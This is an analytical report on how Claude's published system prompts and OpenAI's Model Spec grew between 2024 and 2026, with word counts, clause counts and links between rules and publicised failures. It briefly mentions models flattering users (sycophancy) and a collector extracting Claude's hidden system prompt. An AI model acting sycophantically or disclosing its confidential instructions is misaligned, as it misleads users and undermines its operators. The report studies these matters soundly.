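# How published AI system prompts and model specifications have grown since 2024, and which additions follow known failures

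## The documents and how their growth is measured

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot. The model reads it, but the user normally does not see it. A model specification states how a company's models should behave. The company uses it to guide training and evaluation, and need not show it to the model in each conversation. This report uses "rule document" for points that apply to both.

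Anthropic publishes dated versions of the system prompts in its Claude apps, the earliest dated July 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first published its model specification, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has released new versions since. xAI also publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok.

Some of these documents have grown a lot. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes counted about 350 words in the July 2024 prompt for Claude Opus 3 and about 3,200 in the July 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5. He explains that people add a rule when something goes wrong, and after a year the file is a record of past problems. He bases this largely on the instruction files he keeps for his own coding agents, where he has noticed himself doing this. Testing whether Anthropic and OpenAI work the same way requires a measure of growth that distinguishes new rules from reworded ones, and a standard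 of proof for saying that a failure led to a rule.

### Who reads each document

The model receives the full system prompt in every conversation. The prompt takes up part of the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, which leaves less room for the user's messages, uploaded files, search results and the reply. The blogger Drew Breunig put a full Claude prompt from 2025 at about 23,000 tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text), over 11% of the 200,000 then available. But a company can change a model's behavior quickly by editing the prompt, without training a new model. Breunig thinks that many short instructions in Claude's prompt are "hotfixes", temporary fixes that Anthropic deletes once it has trained the next model to behave that way without them. If he is right, Anthropic may have deleted a rule because the model no longer needs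 it.

A specification acts on a model less directly than a system prompt does. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document is written primarily for people: OpenAI's own staff, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. It therefore includes material that would be odd in a prompt, such as reasons for the rules, a preamble of company goals that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue on their own, and paired examples of compliant and noncompliant answers. At the first release, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* described plans to use the text as guidelines for researchers and for the people who rate model answers during training, and to "explore" how far models could learn from it directly.

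So a new clause in the Model Spec reaches a model through training, which OpenAI acknowledges can lag behind the document. The company says it usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI models against the Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, though part of that gap comes from judging an older model by newer rules. The automated grader is itself a model with the Spec among its instructions, so models do sometimes read the document, but to grade responses.

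Word counts are therefore a poor way to compare system prompts with model specifications, and it makes more sense to compare each document with its own earlier versions. The model must process any words added to Claude's prompt in every chat that uses that prompt. A hundred words added to the Model Spec might be a sample dialogue that illustrates a two-year-old rule, or a new prohibition that no user can override, since OpenAI assigns its rules different levels of authority.

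### What the companies publish

The Anthropic record is partial, and Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page of the collection, lists the limits. The prompts are for the Claude website, desktop apps and mobile apps. Updates to them do not apply to the API, which outside developers use to build Claude into their own products. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when search is on. Anthropic has also worded the index page without mentioning web search. Because the limitation refers only to current models, it is unclear whether the 2024 prompts were partial in the same way.

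Anthropic also leaves out the tool descriptions, which specify what each tool does, what input it needs and what it returns. Other blocks of text depend on which features a user has switched on. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) came across one of these blocks by accident, as he describes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 had a rule about ending abusive conversations with a special tool, but the published prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, did not. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, its reply described detailed rules for it and placed them in a separate block outside the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence on its own, but this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. A count based on the published text may therefore record a clause as removed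 when it has only moved, or as new when it has existed elsewhere for months.

In May 2025 Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who collects system prompts, got Claude to output its own. Breunig counted 16,739 words in the result, nearly 80% of them about tools and how to use them. One section alone described 14 tools, and the description of the Google Drive search tool ran to over 1,700 words. The nearest published comparison is the prompt for Claude Opus 4 from the same month, in which Copes counted 1,706 words. These counts suggest that Anthropic publishes about a tenth of the full prompt. The estimate is rough because the text Breunig counted came from the preceding generation, Claude 3.7, and Anthropic never published it.

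Without the tool text, Breunig's total is still more than 3,300 words, roughly double the Opus 4 figure. Some of that difference must come from comparing two models, but it is still a reason not to assume that the published prompt is just the full prompt without the tool text.

Unpublished text may not follow the same trend as published text either. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Claude Code's prompt is separate and isn't in the published collection, so a finding that Claude's prompts have grown applies only to one core prompt in the chat apps.

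The Model Spec is simpler to track because OpenAI has put the source text in a public GitHub repository, where readers can compare whole documents. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it would publish new versions there regularly but would not write a blog post for every update. OpenAI also says the Spec does not contain every internal policy distinction, and a rule can presumably be in force inside the company before it appears in the public text.

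### Four measures of growth

This report compares dated versions of rule documents, each being the text published under one date. Four things can change more or less independently between any two versions.

Length in words or characters is the easiest measure of growth. It matters little which of the two is used, because Breunig's figures for Claude's prompt and for a much shorter OpenAI prompt both come to between 6.5 and 7 bytes per word. Lines are a worse unit, since one line can hold a short sentence or a long paragraph. The text included in an entry affects the count much more than the choice between words and characters. For example, a November 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes to over 4,000 words because it contains two similar sets of instructions.

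A document's length also includes both rules and factual notices, which give the model information but no rule of conduct. The English-language prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of the company's documentation, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. The same paragraph also contains two rules, which require Claude to confirm the events if asked and to keep its opinions on them to itself. Counting only the words in rules therefore requires dividing paragraphs like this one.

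**Clauses** come closer to what people mean when they say a document has more rules. A clause is one instruction that requires, forbids or permits a behaviour, and a sentence may hold several. In the Opus 5 prompt, one 19-word sentence forbids Claude to curse, permits cursing when the person asks for it or curses a lot, and limits it to sparing use. A hand count for this reference, taking each separate behaviour as one clause, gives three, but another reader might well count two.

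OpenAI has made something like a clause count of its own. Guo and Wolfe divided the Model Spec of March 2026 into 225 "focus areas", each "a load-bearing clause", and wrote 596 test prompts to cover them. The count of 225 gives a sense of the document's scale, but it leaves out images and agentic work (tasks in which a model takes actions with tools). It also includes only the clauses that OpenAI chose to test, which may be fewer than the document contains.

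**Special-case exceptions** are clauses that change what the general rule requires, but only in a named situation. The permission to curse when the person does is one, and the demand for restraint counts as part of the same exception. Exceptions get their own tally because past mistakes are likely to show up in them. When a general principle leads to a mistake, a company is likely to keep the principle and add an exception.

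**Text added and removed** is the measure that people most often skip. Let A be the number of words added between two versions and R the number removed. Then:

net growth: N = A − R

turnover: T = A + R

Comparing the total lengths of two versions gives only net growth (N), not turnover (T), which is the number of words added plus the number removed. If a company cuts 600 words from a 3,000-word prompt and writes 600 new ones, net growth is zero, but turnover is 1,200 words and a fifth of the resulting prompt is new. N and T together give the number of words added, A = (T + N)/2, and the number removed, R = (T − N)/2. N alone shows only that T is at least |N|.

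Turnover across a series of versions depends on which versions are compared, whereas net growth is always the last length minus the first. A clause added in one version and removed two versions later counts twice toward turnover when each version is compared with the next, but not at all when only the first and last are compared. Any turnover figure therefore has to come with a list of the versions compared.

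A single update can both add and remove text, so the net change in length does not show what changed. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on being clear about capabilities and limits, clarified its guidance on teenagers and on false premises, and removed outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### A rule that shrank and stayed the same

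Claude's instruction on legal and financial advice is a convenient test because it is short enough to check by hand. The April 16, 2026 wording, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), has two sentences. When asked for such advice, "for example whether to make a trade", Claude avoids confident recommendations and instead provides the facts the person would need to decide "on the topic at hand". It then adds a reminder that it is not a lawyer or financial advisor. By July 24, 2026, in the first prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic had combined the same three instructions into one sentence.

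The counts below were made for this reference. A word is any string between spaces. To measure additions and removals, each pair of versions was compared word by word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The longest sequence of words that both versions share in the same order counts as unchanged, and all other words count as added or removed.

| Measure | April 16, 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
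| Words | 61 | 39 | −22 |
| Clauses | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Words added (A) | | | 12 |
| Words removed (R) | | | 34 |
| Turnover (A + R) | | | 46 |

The rule became 36% shorter but kept all its clauses, so the number of special-case exceptions is the same however the rule is classified. Anthropic put the same 39-word version in the prompt for the older Opus 4.7 on October 30, so the shorter form is not limited to a new model.

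Turnover counts a moved word twice, once as removed and once as added. Four of the twelve "added" words here ("confident recommendations" and "the person") were already in the old text and only changed places. High turnover can therefore come from new policy or from editing that only tidies the text.

The count of zero is also debatable. The April wording applied when someone asked for advice, while the July wording applies to legal or financial "questions", which is arguably broader. If that change was deliberate, the rule now covers more even though its text is shorter. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it was, and a clause count doesn't measure how broadly a rule applies.

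### Willison's reconstructed histories

Anyone comparing Claude's prompts is likely to use Willison's git history of them. Git is the program most software developers use to keep successive versions of their files. Each saved version, called a commit, has a date, and a "diff" shows what changed between two commits. Anthropic published the prompts as documentation pages without such a history, so Willison built one. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes how in April he had Claude Code split the documentation into a file for each model and model family, with "fake git commit dates". In September he had Fable 5.1 build a better version, again with back-dated commits.

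Willison explains that the synthetic commit dates represent each prompt's publication date. An ordinary commit date records when somebody saved a file, but these repeat the dates in Anthropic's headings, so they aren't independent evidence of when a prompt was published. If Anthropic corrected an old entry without notice before Willison copied it, the reconstruction would show the corrected text under the original date.

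The family files also need careful reading. The file for the Opus family lists each model's prompt after its predecessor's, so many of its diffs compare instructions for two different models. A clause may be missing from the newer prompt because the newer model no longer needs it. The September collection also has a separate file for each model version, which isolates the edits Anthropic made while the model stayed the same. Those edits are better evidence that something happened between one prompt and the next.

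Willison finds diffs tiresome to read, so he has GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, summarise each one. He did not trust Claude to summarise its own system prompts. The summaries are useful for finding changes but not for counting them, because Luna is told to pick only the most interesting ones and to skip product lists and any rewording that doesn't alter the meaning. It should therefore leave out the legal-advice edit. Its five-point summary of the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 also omits two changes in answering style that Willison had noted himself, including a rule against words like "genuinely".

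Unchecked summaries can be even less accurate. In *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, the blogger jsynowiec had an AI agent write a report on Willison's April history, and he says he has not verified most of it. The report describes the first Opus 3 prompt as "one dense sentence", but Copes counted about 350 words. It also lists the legal and financial rule among Anthropic's "solved problems", says the rule has been identical in every model family since its introduction, and advises readers who copy it not to change it. Three months after the last prompt in that history, Anthropic had rewritten the rule. The three instructions did survive, so the observation had some basis, but the report presented stable wording as a finding about stable policy.

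### From a clause back to a failure

This report grades the link between a clause and a publicised failure as stated, inferred or absent. A link is stated when the company itself says that the failure led to the clause. It is inferred when outsiders connect the two because of timing or content and the company has not confirmed it.

An addition can come with a reason but no stated link to a failure. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic has Claude refer people with eating disorders to one American helpline instead of another, "because NEDA has been permanently disconnected". Anthropic does not say that Claude ever gave anyone the disconnected number, though it may have.

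Inferred links between additions and earlier events vary greatly in strength. Breunig calls a 2025 rule against opening with flattery "clearly inspired" by a sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and adds that the episode came too late for Anthropic to train against the behaviour. This gives a reason for putting the rule in the prompt, in addition to the timing. Willison noticed that a long section against reproducing song lyrics appeared in Fable 5.1's prompt within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted that this was coincidence. The timing is striking, but the match in content is looser than it appears, because the suit as he describes it concerns training on databases of lyrics, while the new clauses govern what Claude writes. Willison suggests that the neighbouring rule against drawing copyrighted characters may instead exist because the model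 can now draw well enough for the issue to arise.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a failure led to a new clause, because publicised failures are so common. Suppose they occur at random, at an average of r a month, and have no influence on the prompts. The chance that at least one occurred in the w months before a clause was added is 1 − e^(−rw). With one failure a month and a two-month window, that is 86%. If only one failure in ten concerns the clause's subject, the chance that a relevant one occurred in that window is 18%. The rates are illustrative, but they show why a close match of subject should count for more than a short gap between dates.

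OpenAI names four recurring sources of changes to the Model Spec: public issues and feedback, internal issues found in development and testing, changes in its behaviour and safety policies, and new capabilities and products. Only the first would include a failure in the news, and it also covers confusing wording and ordinary complaints. The sources also overlap. A company may find a fault in its own testing weeks before a newspaper reports it, and publish the resulting rule weeks after the report. A new model's prompt also puts many changes under one date, regardless of why each was made.

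A company's statement that a failure led to a rule is much better evidence, since the company knows why it wrote the rule. But it establishes less than people tend to infer, because the failure could have played a part in a rule that the company would have written anyway.

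## May 2024 to April 2025: the first Model Spec and its rewrite

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, and called it a first draft. On February 12, 2025, it released a reorganised text about three times as long. A revision on April 11 changed the length by less than 0.2%. The February rewrite is hard to trace to particular events because OpenAI published nine months of decisions at once.

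### Objectives, rules and defaults

OpenAI's first *Model Spec* (2024) sorts its principles into objectives, rules and defaults. The objectives are for the model to help the developer and the end user, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. These can conflict. For example, the model cannot serve both the user and humanity if the user wants help harming someone. OpenAI calls the objectives a partial order on preferences, meaning that they rank one action above another only in clear-cut cases.

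Rules and defaults cover the other cases. A rule has the form "never do X" or "if X then do Y", and neither developers nor users can override it. A default is what the assistant does unless a developer or user asks for something else.

The document has 17 headed instructions, with 56 titled examples. Six of the instructions are rules: follow the chain of command, comply with the law, don't provide information hazards, respect creators' rights, protect privacy, and don't produce content unsuitable for work. One is an exception for transforming text that the user supplies. The other ten are defaults, such as asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty. There are more instructions than headings, since several headings cover more than one subject. The rule on information hazards, for instance, bans both encouraging self-harm and helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear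 weapons.

Joanne Jang, then a product manager at OpenAI, told The Verge in May 2024 that the framework would help people tell intended behavior from a bug. She also asked whose law models should follow, if they should follow the law, which the draft left open. *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, remarked on how complex it is to combine rules and objectives with defaults that others can override.

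### A level of authority for every section

For the February version, OpenAI (2025) replaced the three categories with a level of authority for each section of instructions. Developers and users cannot override platform-level sections. Developer-level sections are defaults that developers can override, and user-level sections are defaults that either developers or users can override, but only explicitly. Even an implicit request can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without having to mention swearing.

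Messages in a conversation also have levels of authority. OpenAI's system messages have platform authority, developers' messages have developer authority, and users' messages have user authority. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them.

To apply this ordering, called the chain of command, the assistant first gathers every instruction in the Spec and the conversation that might be relevant to the request. It drops any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction. It then drops any that a later message at the same level contradicts or makes irrelevant, and follows the rest.

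In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The section on objectivity has only user-level authority, so the developer's instruction overrides it and the approved answer argues against the policy. In another example, a developer sets up a library assistant to provide the full text of any book. Respect for creators' rights is a platform-level rule, so the assistant refuses.

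Of the 51 sections with a level, 20 are platform, 1 is developer, 12 are user and 18 are guidelines. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the platform sections, which make up about two-fifths of the 51. The share was about the same in the first version, if its exception counts as a rule.

OpenAI chose this structure partly for practical reasons. It considered its broad goals too vague to settle conflicts, and thought that having a model work out every answer from first principles would be impractical and less predictable. Defaults give a predictable answer that developers can still change.

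The other reason concerns the goal to "benefit humanity", which was an objective of the assistant in May 2024. Under the February 2025 text, the assistant may use that goal to interpret its instructions, but must not act on it directly unless someone tells it to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* later described the goal as the company's own.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the whole structure had changed. In his reading, the rules used to sit above and outside the chain of command and are now part of it, so whoever is at platform level can change the other rules. He thinks the clearer levels mostly don't change how the spec functions, but he agrees with the AI researcher John Schulman that the new version is much clearer.

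The text partly supports his point about platform-level power. A later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level, and OpenAI's system messages are at the same level as the Spec's strictest sections, so a system message could in principle override one of those sections. But OpenAI also placed adherence to the Spec "above all else" and told the assistant to default to inaction when two platform-level principles conflict. The power may not be new, because the May 2024 text had already given the whole Spec platform-level authority.

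### How much longer, and where

The comparison is cleanest without the sample dialogues in both versions. The figures below are hand counts and estimates. The word counts are based on 6.5 to 7 characters per word, the rate found earlier for system prompts.

| Measure | May 8, 2024 | February 12, 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters outside the examples | 28,000 | about 80,000 | 2.9 |
| Words outside the examples | 4,000–4,300 | 11,400–12,300 | 2.9 |
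| Headed instructions | 17 | 51 | 3.0 |
| Worked examples | 56 | 153 | 2.7 |
| Sections on restrictions that contain an exception | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |

The last row covers the rules on what the assistant must refuse or limit. The four exceptions in May 2024 were for information with harmless uses, public officials' contact details, scientific and creative contexts, and transforming supplied text. Four of the eleven exceptions in February 2025 apply to restrictions that the first version did not have. For example, the new restriction on targeted political persuasion has an exception for general persuasive writing.

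The Verge's *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics* reported a larger increase, from around 10 pages to 63 in the new document. In the same report, Jang, by then on OpenAI's model behavior team, worried that because of the length "not many people may have time to sit down and really process the nuances".

Page counts depend on layout, and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* gave almost three times as many pages as The Verge for the same update. The Verge's two figures may also count different things. February's full text has 180,000 characters, or about 2,860 per page over 63 pages. The first version has a similar number per page, 2,800 over ten pages, only if its sample dialogues are left out. So the sixfold growth may come from comparing a printout without the dialogues to one with them. The Verge's report doesn't confirm this, but the table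 doesn't support a sixfold increase.

Instructions and OpenAI's commentary on them account for under 40% of the growth, if the 56 examples of May 2024 were as long on average as February's. February's examples average 650 characters and total about 100,000. At that average, the May version would have had about 65,000 characters in all, and the document would have grown by about 115,000. Examples would account for roughly 55% of the growth, and the overview and definitions for perhaps another 7%. The instructions and commentary would have grown from around 20,000 characters to a little over 60,000.

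There are also fewer new subjects than new headings. Of the 51 sections in February, about 28 deal with something the first version already covered, often as a paragraph under another heading, so about 11 of the 34 extra headings come from splitting up old material. The other 23 or so are new subjects, though another reader would classify a few differently. Thirteen of them concern manner, including empathy, optimism, accents and how to respond to a microphone test. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a later update that retired most of the detailed style guidance. Only five of the 23 are platform-level rules: sexual content involving minors, targeted political manipulation, violent extremism, imminent physical danger and the use of preset voices.

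Examples can change policy without any new clause. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in the first version the assistant could answer a user who insisted that the Earth is flat with "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" In the February version, the approved reply to the same claim begins by pointing out that the scientific consensus disagrees. OpenAI also used a reply similar to the old one as an example of a violation, in a dialogue where a user says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind.

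Some of the longer text is also more permissive. The first version barred anything unsuitable for a professional setting, including slurs and unsolicited profanity. The February rule on sexual and violent content is narrower and makes exceptions for scientific, historical, news and creative contexts. The February version treats profanity under a guideline, which a user can override, for example by asking for rude rap lyrics.

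### How one exception gained its conditions

Both versions include the exception for transforming a user's text, with the same two examples, a translation of a question about buying cannabis and a reformatted list of people's contact details. The May 2024 wording was 110 words long. OpenAI wrote that the assistant should "never refuse" to transform or analyse content the user had supplied, whatever the other rules required. This applied only if the result added no significant new information and the user supplied the content itself, not just a link or a book title. The assistant also had to assume that the user had the right to share the content.

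The February text is about 400 words long. Some 230 of them are instructions and 170 are commentary. OpenAI kept the two conditions and the assumption about rights, and changed the rest as follows:

1. "Never refuse" became an instruction to comply with "limited requests".
2. The exception now lifts only two categories of restriction. One covers material such as weapons instructions and private data, and the other covers material such as erotica and gore. Sexual content involving minors stays forbidden even if the user supplied it.
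3. The condition about new information became more specific. The assistant must not fill in missing parts of disallowed content, refine dangerous details, or correct instructions meant to cause harm.
4. A good reason, such as research, does not entitle the user to new disallowed material.
5. The exception covers information only. The assistant may not carry out a forbidden action because someone describes the action as a "translation".

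By a hand count, the rule went from four clauses to ten, and nearly every new clause narrows the original permission. Under the first version, if a user had pasted in a faulty recipe for a weapon and asked for an improved summary, the assistant would have had to judge whether the improvement was "significant". Under the second, the assistant may summarise the recipe but not correct its errors.

The commentary explains, as the first version did not, that translating or reformatting text users already have adds little risk, and that other software can do it anyway. Repairing a faulty recipe would give users something they did not have, so the new conditions follow from this reasoning. OpenAI does not mention any incident in which someone abused the exception. It may have found the gap in testing or by rereading the words "never refuse".

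Readers could also misunderstand the first version's exception, which OpenAI had written separately for requests like the cannabis translation. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* presents the translation as a contradiction between rules, which ChatGPT settles because the instruction to follow users' requests comes before the one to withhold hazardous information. The exception is easier to notice in the February version, where its title is "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content".

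### Feedback, research and public complaints

OpenAI attributed the rewrite to feedback on the first version, alignment research, and what it had learned from serving users. It had invited public comments for two weeks after the first release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Model Spec aims to guide AI behavior*. It later ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI says these studies led to some modifications but does not identify them.

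OpenAI also began testing its models with difficult prompts written for each principle. Early results showed a significant improvement over its best system from May 2024. OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to better training, but acknowledged that policy changes might account for some of it.

The rewrite is also longer partly because its purpose changed. In 2024 OpenAI described its list of rules as not exhaustive, but it intended the February 2025 chapter on restrictions to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. A complete list has to include rules that OpenAI previously took for granted. For example, the section on sexual content involving minors is new, but the earlier ban on erotica would already have ruled such content out. A rule's first appearance in the public text is therefore weak evidence of a new policy, and even weaker evidence of a recent failure.

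There is better evidence that a few additions followed known failures. The February text includes a yes-or-no question about whether it would be okay to misgender one person if doing so could stop a nuclear war. The approved answer is "Yes". OpenAI marks both "No" and a long discussion of the complexities as violations, under an instruction not to resort to false neutrality where there is no real moral ambiguity. The Verge connects this example to March 2024, when Elon Musk attacked Google's chatbot for answering "no" to a version of the question about the former Olympian Caitlyn Jenner, and reports that OpenAI said it wanted to consider the problem in the update. This is a second-hand report of a link between a clause and a publicised failure, and the failure was a competitor's. The first Model Spec came out about two months after that episode and had no such example, so OpenAI did not respond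 to it immediately.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them, also got its own section. Under it, the facts in an answer must not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a user who asks for criticism should get some. In one example, a user submits a haiku that breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. An answer that only praises the poem is a violation because it doesn't mention the pattern.

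Jang told The Verge that users should not have to engineer their prompts carefully to stop the model from just agreeing with them. OpenAI also said users had requested critical feedback. These statements link the section to general complaints rather than to a particular incident. The section also predates the best-known case of sycophancy, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so that update cannot have caused it.

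OpenAI also links the passage on erotica to feedback. It writes that after the first release, many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow such content in suitable contexts. But OpenAI had already said in the May 2024 Spec, which one of the February examples quotes, that it was exploring the idea, so the feedback may have strengthened an existing plan. Explicit erotica remained off limits by default.

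The new section on political manipulation bars help with persuasion aimed at specific people or demographic groups. OpenAI says this is because its models are getting better at persuading, and mentions no case in which one of them manipulated voters.

Other connections are guesses, and some do not hold up. Mowshowitz recommended splitting the information hazards rule in two in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, his review of the first version, because he thought one part mattered more and needed to be harder to work around. The February version has separate sections for information hazards and self-harm. OpenAI does not credit him, and it might have separated weapons from suicide anyway when reorganising the document.

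The Verge mentions the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI alongside the rules on copyright and paywalls, and a teenager's suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot alongside the rule on self-harm. The May 2024 version already contained the copyright rule, with its examples about song lyrics and a paywalled article, and the sentence forbidding the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. At most, such events could explain what OpenAI later added to these rules, such as the instruction to tell users in distress that they are not alone.

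### The revision of April 11, 2025

The next dated version, from April (OpenAI, 2025), is 300 characters longer than February's, which had 180,000. One substantive edit near the beginning concerns "misaligned goals", one of three broad types of risk that OpenAI lists. The February version said the assistant might pursue the wrong objective because it misunderstood the task or because a third party misled it. In April, OpenAI added "misalignment" as a third reason.

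The new wording is nearly circular, but it extends the definition of the risk to cover a model whose own goals are wrong. The remedies in the same paragraph did not change. They include following the chain of command and asking clarifying questions, which seem better suited to a misunderstanding than to a model with goals of its own. OpenAI did not cite an incident as the reason for the edit.

The only other difference in the opening chapters is a corrected typo, "a" to "an". The two edits add 15 characters, so the remaining 285 of the net increase come from later chapters. The amount of text added and deleted may have been much larger than the net increase.

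## July 2024 to August 2025: Claude's prompts grow, then halve

Claude Sonnet 3.5's prompt roughly doubled in length between July and November 2024, and the first Claude Opus 4 prompt, in May 2025, was 13% to 21% shorter than the November one. Ten weeks later, Anthropic had made the Opus 4 prompt longer than Sonnet 3.5's November prompt. Copes counted a much larger rise and fall, from 962 words in July to 4,112 in November and 1,706 in May, mostly because Anthropic had published two nearly identical copies of the November prompt on the same page.

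### The prompts of July 12, 2024

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reports that Alex Albert of Anthropic announced the log of prompts on August 26, 2024. The first entries were therefore about six weeks old when they became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* notes that Amanda Askell, also of Anthropic, had posted an earlier Claude 3 prompt in March.

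The July entries cover three models, and Copes counts about 114 words for Haiku 3, 350 for Opus 3 and 962 for Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Haiku 3* (2024), a Spanish documentation page, reproduces the seven-sentence Haiku 3 prompt in English. After giving the assistant's name and the date, Anthropic tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would, to keep answers to simple questions short, and to be thorough on complex ones. Claude may help with all sorts of tasks, uses Markdown (a simple formatting notation) for code, and does not mention these instructions unless they are relevant to the question.

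Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) includes a version of the Opus 3 prompt dated May 29, 2026, which keeps the August 2023 cutoff. It starts much like Haiku's prompt but also has Claude explain that it cannot open links or videos. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported that the July prompts for Opus and Sonnet also let Claude warn that it may "hallucinate", or make things up, about very obscure subjects.

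Sonnet 3.5 was the newest of the three models and had by far the most instructions. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* (2024) uses 187 words, nearly a fifth of the total, mostly to require Claude to act as if it cannot recognize faces. Other instructions cover controversial topics, invented citations and long tasks. Claude must not apologize when it declines a request, and must not open with filler such as "Of course!" or "Great!". One sentence bans the word "Certainly" at the start of a reply "in any way". Willison (2024) enjoyed this passage because it hinted at an annoying habit that Anthropic had tried to correct.

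The July prompts differ so much in length that growth since then depends heavily on which model is the starting point. The prompt grew almost fivefold from Opus 3 to Opus 4. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, found that the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 prompts differed only in their model descriptions and one full stop, so the prompt grew by less than 80% from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.

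### A duplicated prompt and one real jump

On September 9, 2024, Anthropic split the Sonnet 3.5 entry into one prompt for text chats and another for chats with images. The two are the same except for the section on images. The entry's total word count almost doubled, but the only new wording that day was 33 words on news after the model's cutoff.

The lengths of the two November prompts follow from Copes's total. Let T be the length of the text-only prompt. The other prompt has the same text plus the 187 words on images, and the two headings on the page add 5 words:

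T + (T + 187) + 5 = 4,112, so T = 1,960

The other rows in this table come from hand counts of the words that changed between versions.

| Sonnet 3.5 version | Text chats | Chats with images | Whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 12, 2024 | | 962 | 962 |
| September 9, 2024 | about 810 | about 995 | about 1,810 |
| October 22, 2024 | about 1,940 | about 2,130 | about 4,070 |
| November 22, 2024 | about 1,960 | about 2,150 | 4,112 |

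Counting the image section in both versions, the prompt grew from 962 words in July to about 2,150. About 95% of that growth came on October 22, when Anthropic released a new version of the model that it also called Sonnet 3.5.

In October Anthropic added instructions on conversation, sensitive subjects, ambiguous requests, Markdown spacing and its own products. It also deleted four rules totalling 136 words, including the bans on apologies and on "Certainly!". It replaced them with a ban on caveats about honesty, with ten sample phrases such as "I aim to be direct and honest". The samples are all versions of the same phrase and look as if someone compiled them from real replies, though Anthropic does not say so.

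The September rule on recent news grew in the same update. Anthropic had told Claude never to call events after its cutoff "unverified or rumors", and to mention the cutoff instead. In October it extended the ban to calling them inaccurate or saying that they only "allegedly" happened, and added a separate paragraph that lets Claude discuss such events without confirming or denying them or repeating its cutoff date. The rule went from 33 words to 157 in six weeks. This fits the pattern Copes describes, in which an old rule gets "a second paragraph and an exception" when a new problem appears. Anthropic does not mention a case that prompted either edit.

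The November edit is better evidence of a response to observed behavior, because the model had not changed. Anthropic added 115 words to the text-only prompt and removed 94, for a net increase of 21. Of the added words, 86 are a rule against bullet points and numbered lists unless the user asks for a list. Anthropic kept a paragraph on how many spaces to put before a nested bullet point. It removed a passage about Claude operating a computer, and two sentences that favored concise answers.

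### Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 4

Sonnet 3.7 followed in February 2025 with a prompt dated the 24th. 一泽Eze (2025) compared it with Sonnet 3.5's in *Claude 3.7 核心提示词曝光* and found that Anthropic had strengthened Claude's personality. Near the beginning of the prompt, Anthropic describes Claude as an "intelligent and kind assistant" that enjoys helping people. Anthropic also reworded the rules for counting letters and for classic puzzles.

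The first Opus 4 prompt, in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025), is dated May 22. It has 1,706 words, which makes it 13% shorter than the November prompt for text chats, 21% shorter than the one for chats with images, and 59% shorter than the whole November entry. The comparison with the text-chat prompt is probably the fairest, because the Opus 4 prompt has no section on images. Anthropic may have moved the image rules into text that it doesn't publish.

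The Opus 4 prompt omits several passages from November 2024, including the warnings about hallucination, the instructions on Markdown spacing, the ban on "I aim to be direct", and a long paragraph permitting help with sensitive subjects. It has new passages on users' wellbeing, child safety, malicious code and how to decline a request. Product information and advice on prompting take up about 335 words, a fifth of the prompt. The equivalent passage in the July 2024 prompt for Sonnet 3.5 had 113 words, so this material accounts for about 30% of the difference in length between the two prompts.

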